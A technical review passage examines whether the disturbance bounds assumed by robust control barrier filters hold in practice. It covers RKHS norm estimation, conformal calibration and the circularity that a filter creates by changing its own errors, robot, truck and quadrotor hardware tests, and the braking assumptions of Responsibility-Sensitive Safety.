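Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate a function's norm without using random functions. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and, for each grid, compute the smallest norm consistent with the measurements. This norm rises towards the true one, and for sufficiently smooth functions and certain kernels, theory gives the form of the curve it follows. They fit a curve of that form and extrapolate it to zero grid spacing. For sin(2πx) and one common kernel, the estimate was 21.190, and the true norm is 21.192.

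A second version is meant to give an upper limit, and gave 21.288 in the same case. Wenzel and colleagues write that this limit always exceeded the true norm where they could calculate it, but their results contain one exception. With a rougher kernel, the limit for sin(2πx) was 4.49873, just below the true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible, but it fits their description of the algorithms as partly heuristic, since the theory concerns infinitely fine grids and the algorithms would miss a bump between the points of the finest grid.

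The method also needs noise-free measurements that can be taken safely anywhere in the region. This is realistic for a function on a computer, such as the slow controller that the paper's example aims to replace with a fast approximation, but not for the model error of a machine that must not leave its safe set. The paper used up to 513 points in one dimension and 81 × 81 in two. Keeping the two-dimensional spacing in four dimensions would take 43 million points.

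### Wrong numbers in a safety filter

SafeOpt's failure rates do not carry over directly to barrier filters. One mistaken trial makes a SafeOpt run unsafe, whereas a barrier filter keeps correcting its commands, so exceeding the bound slightly or briefly may have no effect. But the filter also runs for much longer, which gives an exceedance more opportunities to do harm. A few simulations from 2026 test safety filters directly.

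*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) simulates an attack on a system with a robust barrier filter. The attacker drives the system out of its safe set when the filter's bound on the estimation error covers only normal operation, but does not when the bound also covers the attack.

*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) simulates an object that must not cross a boundary while short, strong pushes act on it. The paper compares its filter with two versions of a robust reachability filter, which computes in advance the states from which a machine can stay safe against every disturbance up to a fixed size. The pushes exceeded that size, and in the displayed runs the object crossed the boundary under both versions. Across a larger set of runs, raising the assumed size made crossings rarer, but the filter then interfered more with the object's task.

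The paper's own filter assumes a limit on the total disturbance over time instead of on its size at any moment. It matched the safety of the most conservative robust filters with less interference. But the simulated pushes violated the rival filters' bound and not the new filter's, so the comparison tests only the rivals with a wrong bound. A total limit of 1 m/s allows a push of 10 m/s² for just under a tenth of a second, but a steady push of only 0.1 m/s² reaches that limit in ten seconds, so a limit on size would be the better assumption in a steady wind.

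For a car, the uncertain quantity may be the grip between tyres and road. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car on a track, with a controller designed to drive too fast and a safety filter that gets its barrier function from a neural network. The filter takes the grip as an input, so a user can enter a value that differs from the true one. With the correct value, the car stayed within the track's boundaries across the tested range of grip, from 0.4 to 2.0.

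Sahin and colleagues warn that a filter designed for more grip than the tires have can overestimate the set of states from which the car can still stay on the track. For example, on a bend with a radius of 17 m, a car can hold 12.9 m/s if the grip is 1.0 but only 11.6 m/s if it is 0.8, so a filter designed for 1.0 could let the car enter the bend too fast when the grip is 0.8.

Assuming too little grip may also be unsafe. If the filter uses the assumed grip to predict the car's motion, a car with more grip would turn more sharply than predicted and could cross the inside edge. A designer who is unsure of a disturbance bound can choose a larger one and lose only performance, but with a physical parameter such as grip, an error in either direction may be unsafe.

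## When using a measured bound changes the error it measured

An engineer can measure the model error on the running machine and calculate the bound r from the measurements instead of guessing it. Conformal prediction does this with a known probability of success and without an RKHS norm or a Lipschitz constant, but it requires future runs to resemble the measured ones. A safety filter that uses the new r changes how the machine moves, which may itself make future runs differ from the measured ones.

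### From recorded runs to a bound

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for fitting the model separate from the data for measuring its error. To get an r that holds in at least 90% of runs, the engineer does the following:

1. Fit the model to one set of data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run the machine n times for a fixed time T, from randomly chosen starting states.
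3. For each run, record the largest model error at any moment. This is the run's score.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as r, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the tolerated failure rate, here 0.1.

With 200 runs, k is 181. By the earlier ranking argument, a new run's score is at most r with probability at least 181/201, or just over 90%. With fewer than nine runs, k is larger than n and the method gives no finite r.

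The time steps within a run need not be independent, as with the earlier count of whole hours. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also scores whole runs, to bound the errors in a state estimate.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of 200 runs, the coverage usually lies between 86% and 94%.

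The ranking argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Scores from independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable. The score from a run with a heavier load, a wetter floor or a different controller may not be exchangeable with the others, and it could be higher than all of them. *Neural Barriers*, whose controller uses conformal intervals, calls exchangeability "a strong assumption" for the time series it studies.

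### Putting the measured bound into a filter

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) uses the conformal r as the assumed bound in the robust barrier condition. If the largest error in a run is at most r, the original safety proof applies to the whole run. Since this happens with probability at least 1 − α, the machine stays in the safe set for time T with at least that probability. The guarantee covers a single run, so a machine that makes many runs needs a much smaller α.

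They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. For five-second runs and α = 0.05, calibration gave r = 0.102. The car stayed in the safe set in all 30 test runs, while an ordinary barrier filter let it get too close. Even if the starting states were random, 30 safe runs would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%. The test was also mild because the learned model could represent the effect of the engine force exactly and lacked only the part of the drag that grows with the square of the speed, so a change in the controller's commands had little direct effect on the error.

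The theorem assumes that the new run's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. Hsu and Tsukamoto allow the controller to differ between runs as long as this assumption holds. But the calibration runs must happen before anyone knows r, so they cannot use the filter that contains r.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that this makes the method circular. The value of r determines the filter's commands, the commands determine where the machine goes, and both affect the model error that r is supposed to cover. The guarantee holds for a controller that the engineer fixes before calibration, but that controller would have to satisfy the robust condition with an r that nobody has measured yet.

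### A filter that makes a safe system unsafe

Their counterexample is simple enough to calculate by hand. The true dynamics and the model are

ẋ = −(1 + x)u and ẋ = u,

so the model error is −(2 + x)u. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and each run starts at a random point x₀, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

During calibration, the controller always commands u = −0.3. The true motion is then ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), which gives

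x(t) = (1 + x₀)e^(0.3t) − 1.

The state only increases, so every calibration run is safe. The size of the error is 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the run. After 2 seconds it is

0.3(1 + (1 + x₀)e^0.6).

This ranges from 0.85 for x₀ = 0 to 1.39 for x₀ = 1. For α = 0.1, the engineer wants the value that 90% of runs stay below, which corresponds to x₀ = 0.9:

r = 0.3(1 + 1.9 × 1.822) ≈ 1.34.

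The engineer now adds a filter with this r and γ = 0.5, and keeps −0.3 as the proposed command. Since h = x, the robust condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34, and the filter commands

u = max(−0.3, 1.34 − 0.5x).

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the command lies between 0.84 and 1.34. According to the model, this moves the system away from the boundary. In reality, the motion is

ẋ = −(1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x),

which takes the system towards the boundary at a speed of at least 1.34. Even from x₀ = 1, it leaves the safe set after 0.63 seconds, and it then continues towards x = −1. Every run is unsafe, although the theorem would have promised safety in at least 90% of them if the scores had been exchangeable.

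The model error is at least 2.5 at the start of every filtered run, but it never exceeded 1.39 in the calibration runs, so r has zero coverage on the filtered runs.

Recalibrating with the filter switched on makes the problem worse. The 90% value under the new filter is 2.73. A filter with r = 2.73 issues stronger commands, which raise the value to 6.6, and the next round raises it to about 18. Each increase in r is meant to make the filter more cautious, but the system leaves the safe set faster each time.

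This is an extreme case, because the model has the sign of the input's effect wrong. A positive command moves the real system towards the boundary and the modelled one away from it. An engineer would see that something was wrong from the calibration runs, where the model predicts a velocity of −0.3 and the system moves at +0.3 or more. The score doesn't show this difference in sign because it records only the size of the error.

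The cause would still be unclear, because a different system, ẋ = u + 0.6 + 0.3x, moves in exactly the same way when u = −0.3. It would produce the same calibration runs and the same r, but the filter would keep it safe because a positive command moves this system away from the boundary. The engineer would have to try another command to tell the two systems apart.

### Missing coverage without a violation

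The effect can also appear when the model is roughly right. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulate a robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles. In the model, the robot moves exactly as commanded, but near an obstacle its actual direction differs from the command by 10° to 32°, depending on the obstacle. They aimed for an r that covers the largest error in at least 90% of runs, and compared four ways of setting it over 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. The table gives the results of the last round.

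| How the filter's r was set | r | Coverage | Runs that stayed in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every round | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with an allowance for the change in r | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The shortfall in coverage is larger than it looks, because without a distribution shift the paper's formula would cover about 98.5% of new runs on average. To allow for chance variation between calibration sets, it takes the 198th smallest of 200 scores, not the 181st. The paper calibrated only once, under a filter with r ≈ 2.75. The resulting smaller r probably let the robot pass closer to the obstacles, where its direction was less predictable.

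All three filters with a margin kept the robot safe in every test run, even though the error exceeded r in a third of the runs with the once-calibrated filter. The safety record alone therefore doesn't distinguish the three. Raising r by 6%, from 2.246 to 2.380, increased coverage from 66.8% to 99.8%, so most of the exceedances were probably small, and small exceedances often do no harm.

The distribution shift is not always dangerous. In the paper's pendulum simulation, a single calibration covered 98% of runs. In its drone simulation, a larger r increased the model error because the drone kept braking sharply in front of areas the filter blocked it from entering. The r measured under this cautious filter was then larger than necessary, and the drone got stuck among the obstacles.

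### An allowance for the next change

The method in the last row of the table works in rounds. In each round, the engineer runs the current filter, with bound r, and measures q, a high order statistic of the scores. This q is valid for the current filter. The bound r′ for the next round must also cover any growth in the error that results from changing the filter:

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

Here κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit change in r. The proof compares two runs from the same starting state, one under each filter. Their largest errors differ by at most κ|r′ − r|, so if q bounds the largest error in the old run, r′ bounds it in the new one. At a chosen confidence level over the calibration data, the new filter then keeps the machine safe in at least 1 − α of runs.

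If κ is below 1 and q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In the maze, r = 2.75, q = 2.246 and κ = 0.3 give r′ = 2.36. A small allowance of about 0.12 therefore restores the guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that if κ is below one third, r settles close to a value that matches the errors under the filter that uses it, up to sampling error.

But the designer has to know κ. The paper derives it from the constants below:

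κ = L_U [L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1)], with Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

L_x and L_u are Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics with respect to the state and the command, respectively. L_εx and L_εu are the same constants for the model error. L_π limits how fast the filter's command changes with the state, and L_U limits how fast it changes with r. A designer can work out L_π and L_U from the filter. The other four constants describe the unknown system, and data alone cannot provide upper limits for them. The method therefore replaces an assumption about the size of the model error with assumptions about how fast the error and the dynamics change.

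The formula can also give a κ much larger than necessary. The exponential arises because a small difference in commands moves the machine to a slightly different place, where its commands differ further. In the maze, the nominal controller alone makes L_π at least 0.6, L_u is at least 1, and T is 12 seconds. A 32° error in direction makes L_εu about 0.55, and L_U is at least 1 wherever the filter is active. These values put κ above 700, whereas the simulation used 0.3, which the paper lists among its settings without deriving it from the constants. The high coverage suggests that 0.3 was large enough in this maze, but a designer who picks κ this way no longer has a proof.

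Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest instead estimating the error's sensitivity from data and subtracting the chance of a wrong estimate from the confidence level. Like the Lipschitz estimates discussed earlier, this estimate needs its own assumptions.

In the counterexample, the engineer starts with the filter for r = 1.34 and measures q = 2.73. With κ = 0.3, the update gives r′ = 3.33, but every run under the new filter has an error of at least 6.6. The value of κ is wrong: in this system it is at least 2, because the error at x = 0 is exactly 2r. With the correct κ, the inequality for r′ has no solution, so the engineer would learn that the method does not work here.

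Constants of this kind are even harder to justify when they describe how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a car planning its path around a pedestrian who reacts to it. The planner needs Lipschitz constants that limit how much the pedestrian's movement can change with the car's position and commands. It also needs an initial safety radius that is already large enough. If a slight difference in the car's speed decides whether the pedestrian crosses or waits, the constant may be too large to be useful.

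### Reweighting old data

Another approach keeps the old calibration data but gives more weight to runs more typical of the new conditions. Weighted conformal prediction weights each run by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. The engineer then takes a weighted order statistic as r.

*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) explains that the method assumes only the mix of cases changes, and that the same case still produces the same distribution of errors. This is often reasonable for a machine, because a new filter does not change the physics. The likelihood ratio is harder to obtain, because it depends on which states the machine will visit under the new filter, and those depend on the unknown dynamics. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal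 Prediction*, point out that existing guarantees need the exact ratio, while in practice people have to estimate it. They prove limits on the resulting failure rate, but these depend on the error in the estimated weights.

Reweighting also requires overlap between the old and new conditions. In the counterexample, every calibration command was −0.3, and the filter starts every run with a command of at least 0.84. The calibration runs contain no information about such commands, so reweighting them cannot help.

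Hsu and Tsukamoto mention a version in which the engineer picks the weights by hand. Its guaranteed probability falls by an amount that depends on how different the old and new scores are. In the counterexample, the old and new scores do not overlap, and with 200 equally weighted runs the guaranteed probability falls below zero. An engineer could not calculate this reduction beforehand without knowing how the errors behave under the new filter.

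The likelihood ratio is easier to obtain if the controller chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for language models and protein design. It starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) known to be safe, and limits how much more likely a new policy can make any action. Data from the safe policy determine how high this limit can be. The paper also warns that using conformal prediction sets to select a policy "nullifies coverage guarantees", a circularity that also affects robust barrier filters.

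Their guarantee limits the average risk. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the selected policy is safe enough with high probability. The proof holds only in the limit of many rounds and assumes a known fallback policy whose risk is already acceptable.

Neither method fits a standard barrier filter well. The filter always gives the same command in the same state, so wherever two filters give different commands, the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite. Guo and colleagues also assume that the situations the policy acts in are independent, whereas a robot's next state depends on its last command.

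### Adapting during operation

Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeability at all. The machine compares each new error with the current bound and adjusts the bound as it goes. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, describe the standard rule:

α_next = α_now + η(α − e)

Here e is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of exceedances, and η sets how fast α_now adjusts. The bound is the order statistic for α_now, so a lower α_now means a larger bound. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, one exceedance lowers α_now by 0.045, and each step without one raises it by 0.005. Nine steps without an exceedance therefore cancel one exceedance, which keeps the long-run rate of exceedances at 10%, even if the controller keeps changing the distribution of errors.

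This guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so the error can still exceed the bound many times in a row. It doesn't cover the next step or the probability that a whole run is safe. If α_now falls to zero or below, the rule requires a bound that covers every possible error, and a barrier filter may then have no permitted command.

The standard rule makes the same adjustment after a near miss as after a catastrophe. The cost-aware version lowers α_now further when an exceedance coincides with a safety violation, in proportion to the violation's severity. It limits both the average frequency of violations and their average cost. But it adjusts α_now only after a violation has happened, and a single crash would barely change either average over a long period of operation.

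## Tests on robots and vehicles

A test on a real machine can reveal disturbances that nobody thought to simulate. Most papers on such tests report whether the machine stayed in its safe set, but few report whether the disturbance stayed within the assumed bound.

### Seven robots crossing a circle

The Robotarium at Georgia Tech is a laboratory where outside users run their programs on small wheeled robots over the internet. Many of these programs have no collision avoidance, so the laboratory provides a barrier filter. In 2021, Emam and colleagues tested a robust version of this filter.

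They describe two ways to obtain the set of possible disturbances. The simpler one is to record many disturbances and draw a box around more than 99% of them, so the box already excludes some of the recorded data. The other is to fit Gaussian processes and use the interval μ ± 2σ, where the multiplier 2 is chosen by hand.

The robot tests relied on the Gaussian processes and several further assumptions. A robot receives two commands, a forward speed and a turning speed, and each can cause errors in three velocities, two for position and one for heading. That makes six unknown factors, but each measurement gives only three equations, so Emam and colleagues set three of the factors to zero by hand. Setting one of these to zero means assuming that a command to drive forward never makes the robot turn. It does when one wheel slips, and they name wheel slip as a cause of collisions. They also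 assume that the disturbance at a given place does not change over time, although they blame some collisions on network delays, which vary over time. Their σ also leaves out the scatter of individual measurements, so with enough data the interval narrows around the average error and may no longer cover an occasional slip.

In the main test, seven robots stood on a circle and repeatedly drove to the opposite side, so their paths crossed in the middle. Each version of the filter ran for 30 minutes. With the ordinary filter, the robots completed 82 crossings but repeatedly violated the distance constraint, starting after five crossings. With the robust filter, they completed 42 crossings without a violation. Three of those crossings took unusually long, probably because of network delays.

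The robust term clearly helped, but it cut the robots' output by about half. Emam and colleagues did not count how often the errors left their intervals, so the result does not show whether the doubtful assumptions held or the margin was large enough to compensate when they failed. In a second test, they weakened the robots' commands by 20% in one quarter of the arena. There were again no violations, and the intervals contained this artificial error at the two corners they examined.

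### A truck that brakes late

Alan and colleagues tested their input-to-state safe filter on a truck in class 8, the heaviest American weight class, without a trailer. The truck had to keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead that braked hard from 16 m/s. They sent the truck's controller a recording of this braking, so the vehicle ahead braked the same way in every run. Here h is the actual distance minus the required distance, in metres.

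An ordinary barrier filter kept h positive in simulation but consistently failed on the truck, because the engine and brakes responded late to its commands. Alan and colleagues treated the difference between commanded and actual acceleration as a disturbance. The largest difference they measured was about 4 m/s², so they assumed a bound of 4.5 m/s².

The filter contains only the margin s²/c described earlier. Here c = ε₀e^(λh), so a positive λ makes the margin largest near and beyond the boundary. Alan and colleagues tested nine settings three times each. The table shows five of the settings, with the limits on h that follow from the assumed bound.

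| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed lower limit on h | Smallest h measured | Extra following distance at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

In all nine settings, h stayed far above its guaranteed limit, and in five it never became negative. However, the measurements provide little information about the guarantees. The second and third settings behaved almost identically on the road, although their guaranteed limits differ by 195 m, and the setting with the strongest guarantee produced the lowest h.

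Even that guarantee does not rule out a crash. The required distance is 2 m when both vehicles have stopped, so an h of −3.8 m would then mean that the truck had hit the vehicle ahead. The lowest measured h was −1.27 m, which left the truck at least 0.7 m away.

If the true disturbance reached 6 m/s², the limit would fall from −40.5 to −72 m for the first setting, but only from −4.4 to about −5.3 m for the fourth. A well-chosen λ therefore makes the limit much less sensitive to a wrong bound.

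A bound measured under one controller may not hold under another, and Alan and colleagues measured the 4.5 m/s² bound under the ordinary filter but used it for the robust one. The disturbance comes from a delay, so its size depends on how abruptly the controller changes its commands. If a controller suddenly demands braking at 6 m/s², the disturbance is 6 m/s² until the brakes respond. Alan and colleagues do not report whether the disturbance stayed below 4.5 m/s² under the robust filter. They also replayed the measured disturbance in a simulation, which reproduced the ordinary filter's failure and the robust filter's success. However, the replayed disturbance could not change with the filter's commands, so the simulation did not test whether the bound holds under the robust filter.

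In *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-Critical Control With Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022) simulated a truck using a recorded road slope and the recorded speed of a vehicle ahead. An observer estimated the slope, which was the unknown disturbance. As with other observers, the safety proof needs a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. Alan and colleagues calculated this limit for an imaginary road whose slope swings between +10° and −10° every 20 seconds, and used the same value for the recorded road instead of taking one from the recording.

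This limit allows the slope to change by about 3° per second, or 3° within 20 m at 20 m/s. Major roads rarely change slope that sharply, so the limit was probably large enough for the slope. But the simulated truck responded to commands 0.8 seconds late, a delay the theorem does not cover. It still kept its distance for the whole run, even when the vehicle ahead braked hard on a steep descent.

### Slopes, wind and moving obstacles

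For their slope test with the tracked robot, Das and Burdick chose a path that would take the robot out of the safe set unless the filter intervened. They plot results from a single run of the robust filter.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar test with a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. The robot had to walk along a ramp 3 m long and 1 m wide that sloped sideways and was covered in slippery plates. The researchers set the filter's margin using disturbances recorded over 5,000 steps on the same ramp, which is close to the best case for a measured bound. The robot stayed within the corridor in four of five runs, but consistently left it with an ordinary filter or no filter.

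The failed run is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a probability of success at each step. In the paper's simulation, that probability is 90% per step, or only 0.9²⁰ (12%) over 20 steps. Four of the five runs succeeded, a much higher rate, so here too the machine's performance is weak evidence of whether the guarantee is valid.

In a quadcopter test in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), the real wind may have exceeded the assumed bounds. The quadcopter flew through a narrow passage while a fan blew across its path. The researchers had fitted wind bounds for different fan speeds beforehand, and the filter switched to the appropriate bounds when the quadcopter met the airflow. The quadcopter got through in 9 of 10 attempts, but with a filter that assumed no wind, it was consistently pushed into the obstacle. The researchers suspect that uneven wind from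 the fan caused the one failure. If so, the bounds were too small for part of the airflow, even though the researchers controlled the fan.

Other recent filters estimate the disturbance in flight. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026), which runs on a palm-sized quadrotor, compares 250,000 possible horizontal forces with the latest measurements and uses the one that fits best. The possible forces range from −0.2 to 0.2 N along each axis, or from −0.1 to 0.1 N when the quadrotor carries a swinging load. This range is still an assumed bound, because the filter cannot select a force outside it. In one test, the researchers cut the load's rope during the flight. This severely tests how quickly the filter adapts, but not whether the range is wide enough, because the load's pull drops to zero, the middle of the range.

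*Neural Barriers* reports tests with a 38 g quadrotor in a wind of 7.62 m/s. Its conformal bound comes from at most 120 recent errors, or about one second of flight. The bound can adjust quickly when the wind changes, but it contains no information about gusts outside that second. To partly account for how a filter affects its own errors, the researchers trained the error model first on 150 seconds of flight under an older robust filter, then on another 150 seconds under the new one. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) likewise sets the bound for a walking robot from its recent motion, and the user chooses the number of standard deviations.

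The clearest attempt to break a filter's assumptions on real hardware is by So and colleagues, who developed LEAP-CBF. A Go2 robot had to walk past four waypoints while a small drone flew nearby. The simulated drone always kept the same heading and speed during training, but in the test the real drone changed its heading at random towards the robot. A filter based on reachability analysis let the robot collide when the drone turned into its path, while LEAP-CBF avoided the collision. LEAP-CBF also had the highest safety rate of the filters compared over the 30-second runs.

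*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a filter against strong disturbances that stay within a fixed limit. In 1,000 simulated trials, a Go2 tried to jump across a 25 cm gap while a trained adversary pushed it with up to 30 N. The new filter succeeded significantly more often than two simpler ones, and a real Go2 then made the jump as a demonstration. This is a much harder test than random pushes would be, but it does not show how the filter would handle pushes above 30 N.

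A combined h can also be negative while the robot satisfies every constraint that went into it. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor flew along a cluttered hallway with a filter that combined many distance constraints into a single h. This h fell slightly below zero several times, which the researchers attribute to modelling errors and changing observations, but the quadrotor satisfied every original constraint throughout the flight.

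### Measuring the gap between simulator and machine

A designer can also measure how far a real machine departs from its simulator and add that difference to the simulation. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for the Robotarium's robots and for a four-legged robot, in three steps:

1. Send the robot to a random place, give it a random command, and compare its movement over one step of the model with the model's prediction. Repeat this many times and take the largest difference as the gap.
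2. Add random disturbances up to the size of the gap to the simulation, and adjust the controller until it succeeds in nearly all simulated trials.
3. Run the controller on the real robot without further tuning.

For the Robotarium, the largest of 600 differences in a combined measure of position and heading was 0.198. By the zero-exceedance calculation, this value covers at least 99.5% of such differences with 95% confidence. Akella and colleagues then checked it against 2,400 observations, including the original 600, and found that it covered more than 99.5% of them. At most 12 of the 1,800 later observations can therefore have exceeded it. This is one of the few hardware studies in which a bound was tested on data not used to set it. For the four-legged robot, they took only 100 observations, enough for 97% coverage, and did not test the bound on further data.

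The controllers then succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot, with randomly placed obstacles. This is good evidence that the procedure produces working controllers, but the measured gap doesn't guarantee that they work. An exceedance rate of 0.5% per step allows an average of one exceedance in a run of 200 steps, the time limit in the simulated trials. The measured gap also applies to random commands, but a controller steering around obstacles chooses its commands quite differently. The simulation draws each disturbance independently, whereas a real robot with a worn wheel may drift the same way at every step.

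*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a more detailed simulator, not a real machine. It lets the gap vary with the state and the command, so the controller can be less cautious where the model is accurate. For a pendulum, it uses a grid with a resolution of 0.0022. If this is the spacing between points, the grid has about 80,000 states, each tested with 25 torques, for a total of about two million trials. A simulator can run that many, but a real pendulum would wear out before completing them. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) continues this line of work.

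### What a run without violations shows

The fifth column of the table gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result of each test above, at 95% confidence. The calculation is the same one that gave a possible failure rate of about 10% after 30 safe runs, adjusted where one run failed.

| Test | Origin of the bound | Runs | Runs with a failure | Failure rate still possible | Check of the bound |
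|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emam and colleagues, seven robots | Gaussian processes, μ ± 2σ | 42 crossings in 30 minutes | 0 | 7% | None in this test |
| Alan and colleagues, truck, ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 | Slightly above the largest measured value | 3 | 0 (smallest h 0.35 m) | 63% | None reported |
| Das and Burdick, tracked robot | Not stated | 1 shown | 0 | 95% | Estimation error compared with its bound |
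| *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, ramp | 5,000 steps on the same ramp | 5 | 1 | 66% | None reported |
| *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, fan | Fitted for each fan speed | 10 | 1 | 39% | Failure blamed on uneven wind |
| Akella and colleagues, Robotarium | Largest of 600 differences | 40 | 0 | 7% | 1,800 further observations |
| Akella and colleagues, four-legged robot | Largest of 100 differences | 10 | 0 | 26% | None reported |

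These percentages assume that the runs were independent, but all 42 crossings took place within half an hour, with the same robots, floor and network. They therefore provide less evidence than 42 crossings on different days would.

Even many successful runs would be stronger evidence that the filter works as built than that its assumed bound holds. In the wall example, the wind exceeded the assumed bound, but the robot took 2.4 seconds to hit the wall, so a two-second test would have recorded a success. A run may also succeed because the machine's other margins were large or because the filter rarely had to act.

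Comparisons with an ordinary filter are more informative. It failed in the circle, truck, slope and ramp tests, which shows that the disturbances there were large enough to matter and that the added margin made a difference. To test the bound itself, an engineer would have to log the disturbance and compare it with r at every step. Better still, the engineer could gradually increase the disturbance until it exceeds r, for example by turning up a fan, and compare how far h falls with the theoretical limit Lδ/γ.

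### Filters that work without their theorem

Engineers can reply that they need fewer accidents, and that a filter can achieve this even when its theorem does not apply. The evidence supports them. The simulated truck with the 0.8-second delay stayed safe even though the theorem did not cover it. In the road test, the truck overran the required distance by only 1.27 m in the worst of the nine settings. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* reports tests of a filter on a real humanoid robot that weighed 102 kg but was modeled as 96 kg. The tests included balancing on one leg and avoiding obstacles under remote control.

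*Shield-Loco* (2026) offers no safety guarantee. Its filter simulates many possible foot placements for a four-legged robot and picks a safe one close to the one the walking controller proposed. It substantially reduced safety violations in simulation and on a real robot, though only on flat ground. By examining the failures, the researchers found that the remaining violations occurred while a foot was moving between two safe placements.

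This is a good reason to use such filters, but it changes what their designers can claim. A theorem with a correct bound covers every disturbance within that bound, including ones no test has produced. Without a correct bound, the evidence for safety comes from test runs and covers only conditions similar to those tested. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand fails, an engineer would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and might have to repeat them after changing the robot's load, floor or software.

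## Assumed limits in deployed systems: road traffic and Ariane 5

Engineers also base safety arguments for deployed systems on assumed worst cases. An automated car can use one to decide how far to stay behind the car in front, and the guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket relied on another. Neither system is a barrier filter, but each depends on a quantity staying below a limit chosen in advance.

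### The gap to the car in front

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems and was using RSS in its automated test cars by 2019.

The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. In the worst case it considers, the car in front suddenly brakes at its assumed limit, b_f. The car behind takes a time ρ to react and may still be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_r or harder until it stops. If the rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f, the rear car needs a gap of at least

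d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f).

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 6 m/s², so it travels 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 = 95.3 m before it stops. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 56.3 m to stop, so the gap must be about 39 m. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it may stop within 45 m, and the gap must be about 50 m.

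A designer who assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² will let the rear car follow at 39 m. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and everything else is as bad as assumed, the rear car hits it at 11.6 m/s, or 42 km/h. But if the rear car brakes at 7 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, it just stops in time. As with barrier filters, a pessimistic assumption elsewhere can hide a limit that is too low. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios for testing, notes that RSS can overestimate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision.

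*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove that the rules for driving in a lane prevent collisions within the model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than b_f, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident".

### Ice, hills and worn brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined what a designer would have to know to use the formula on real roads. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of the three, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

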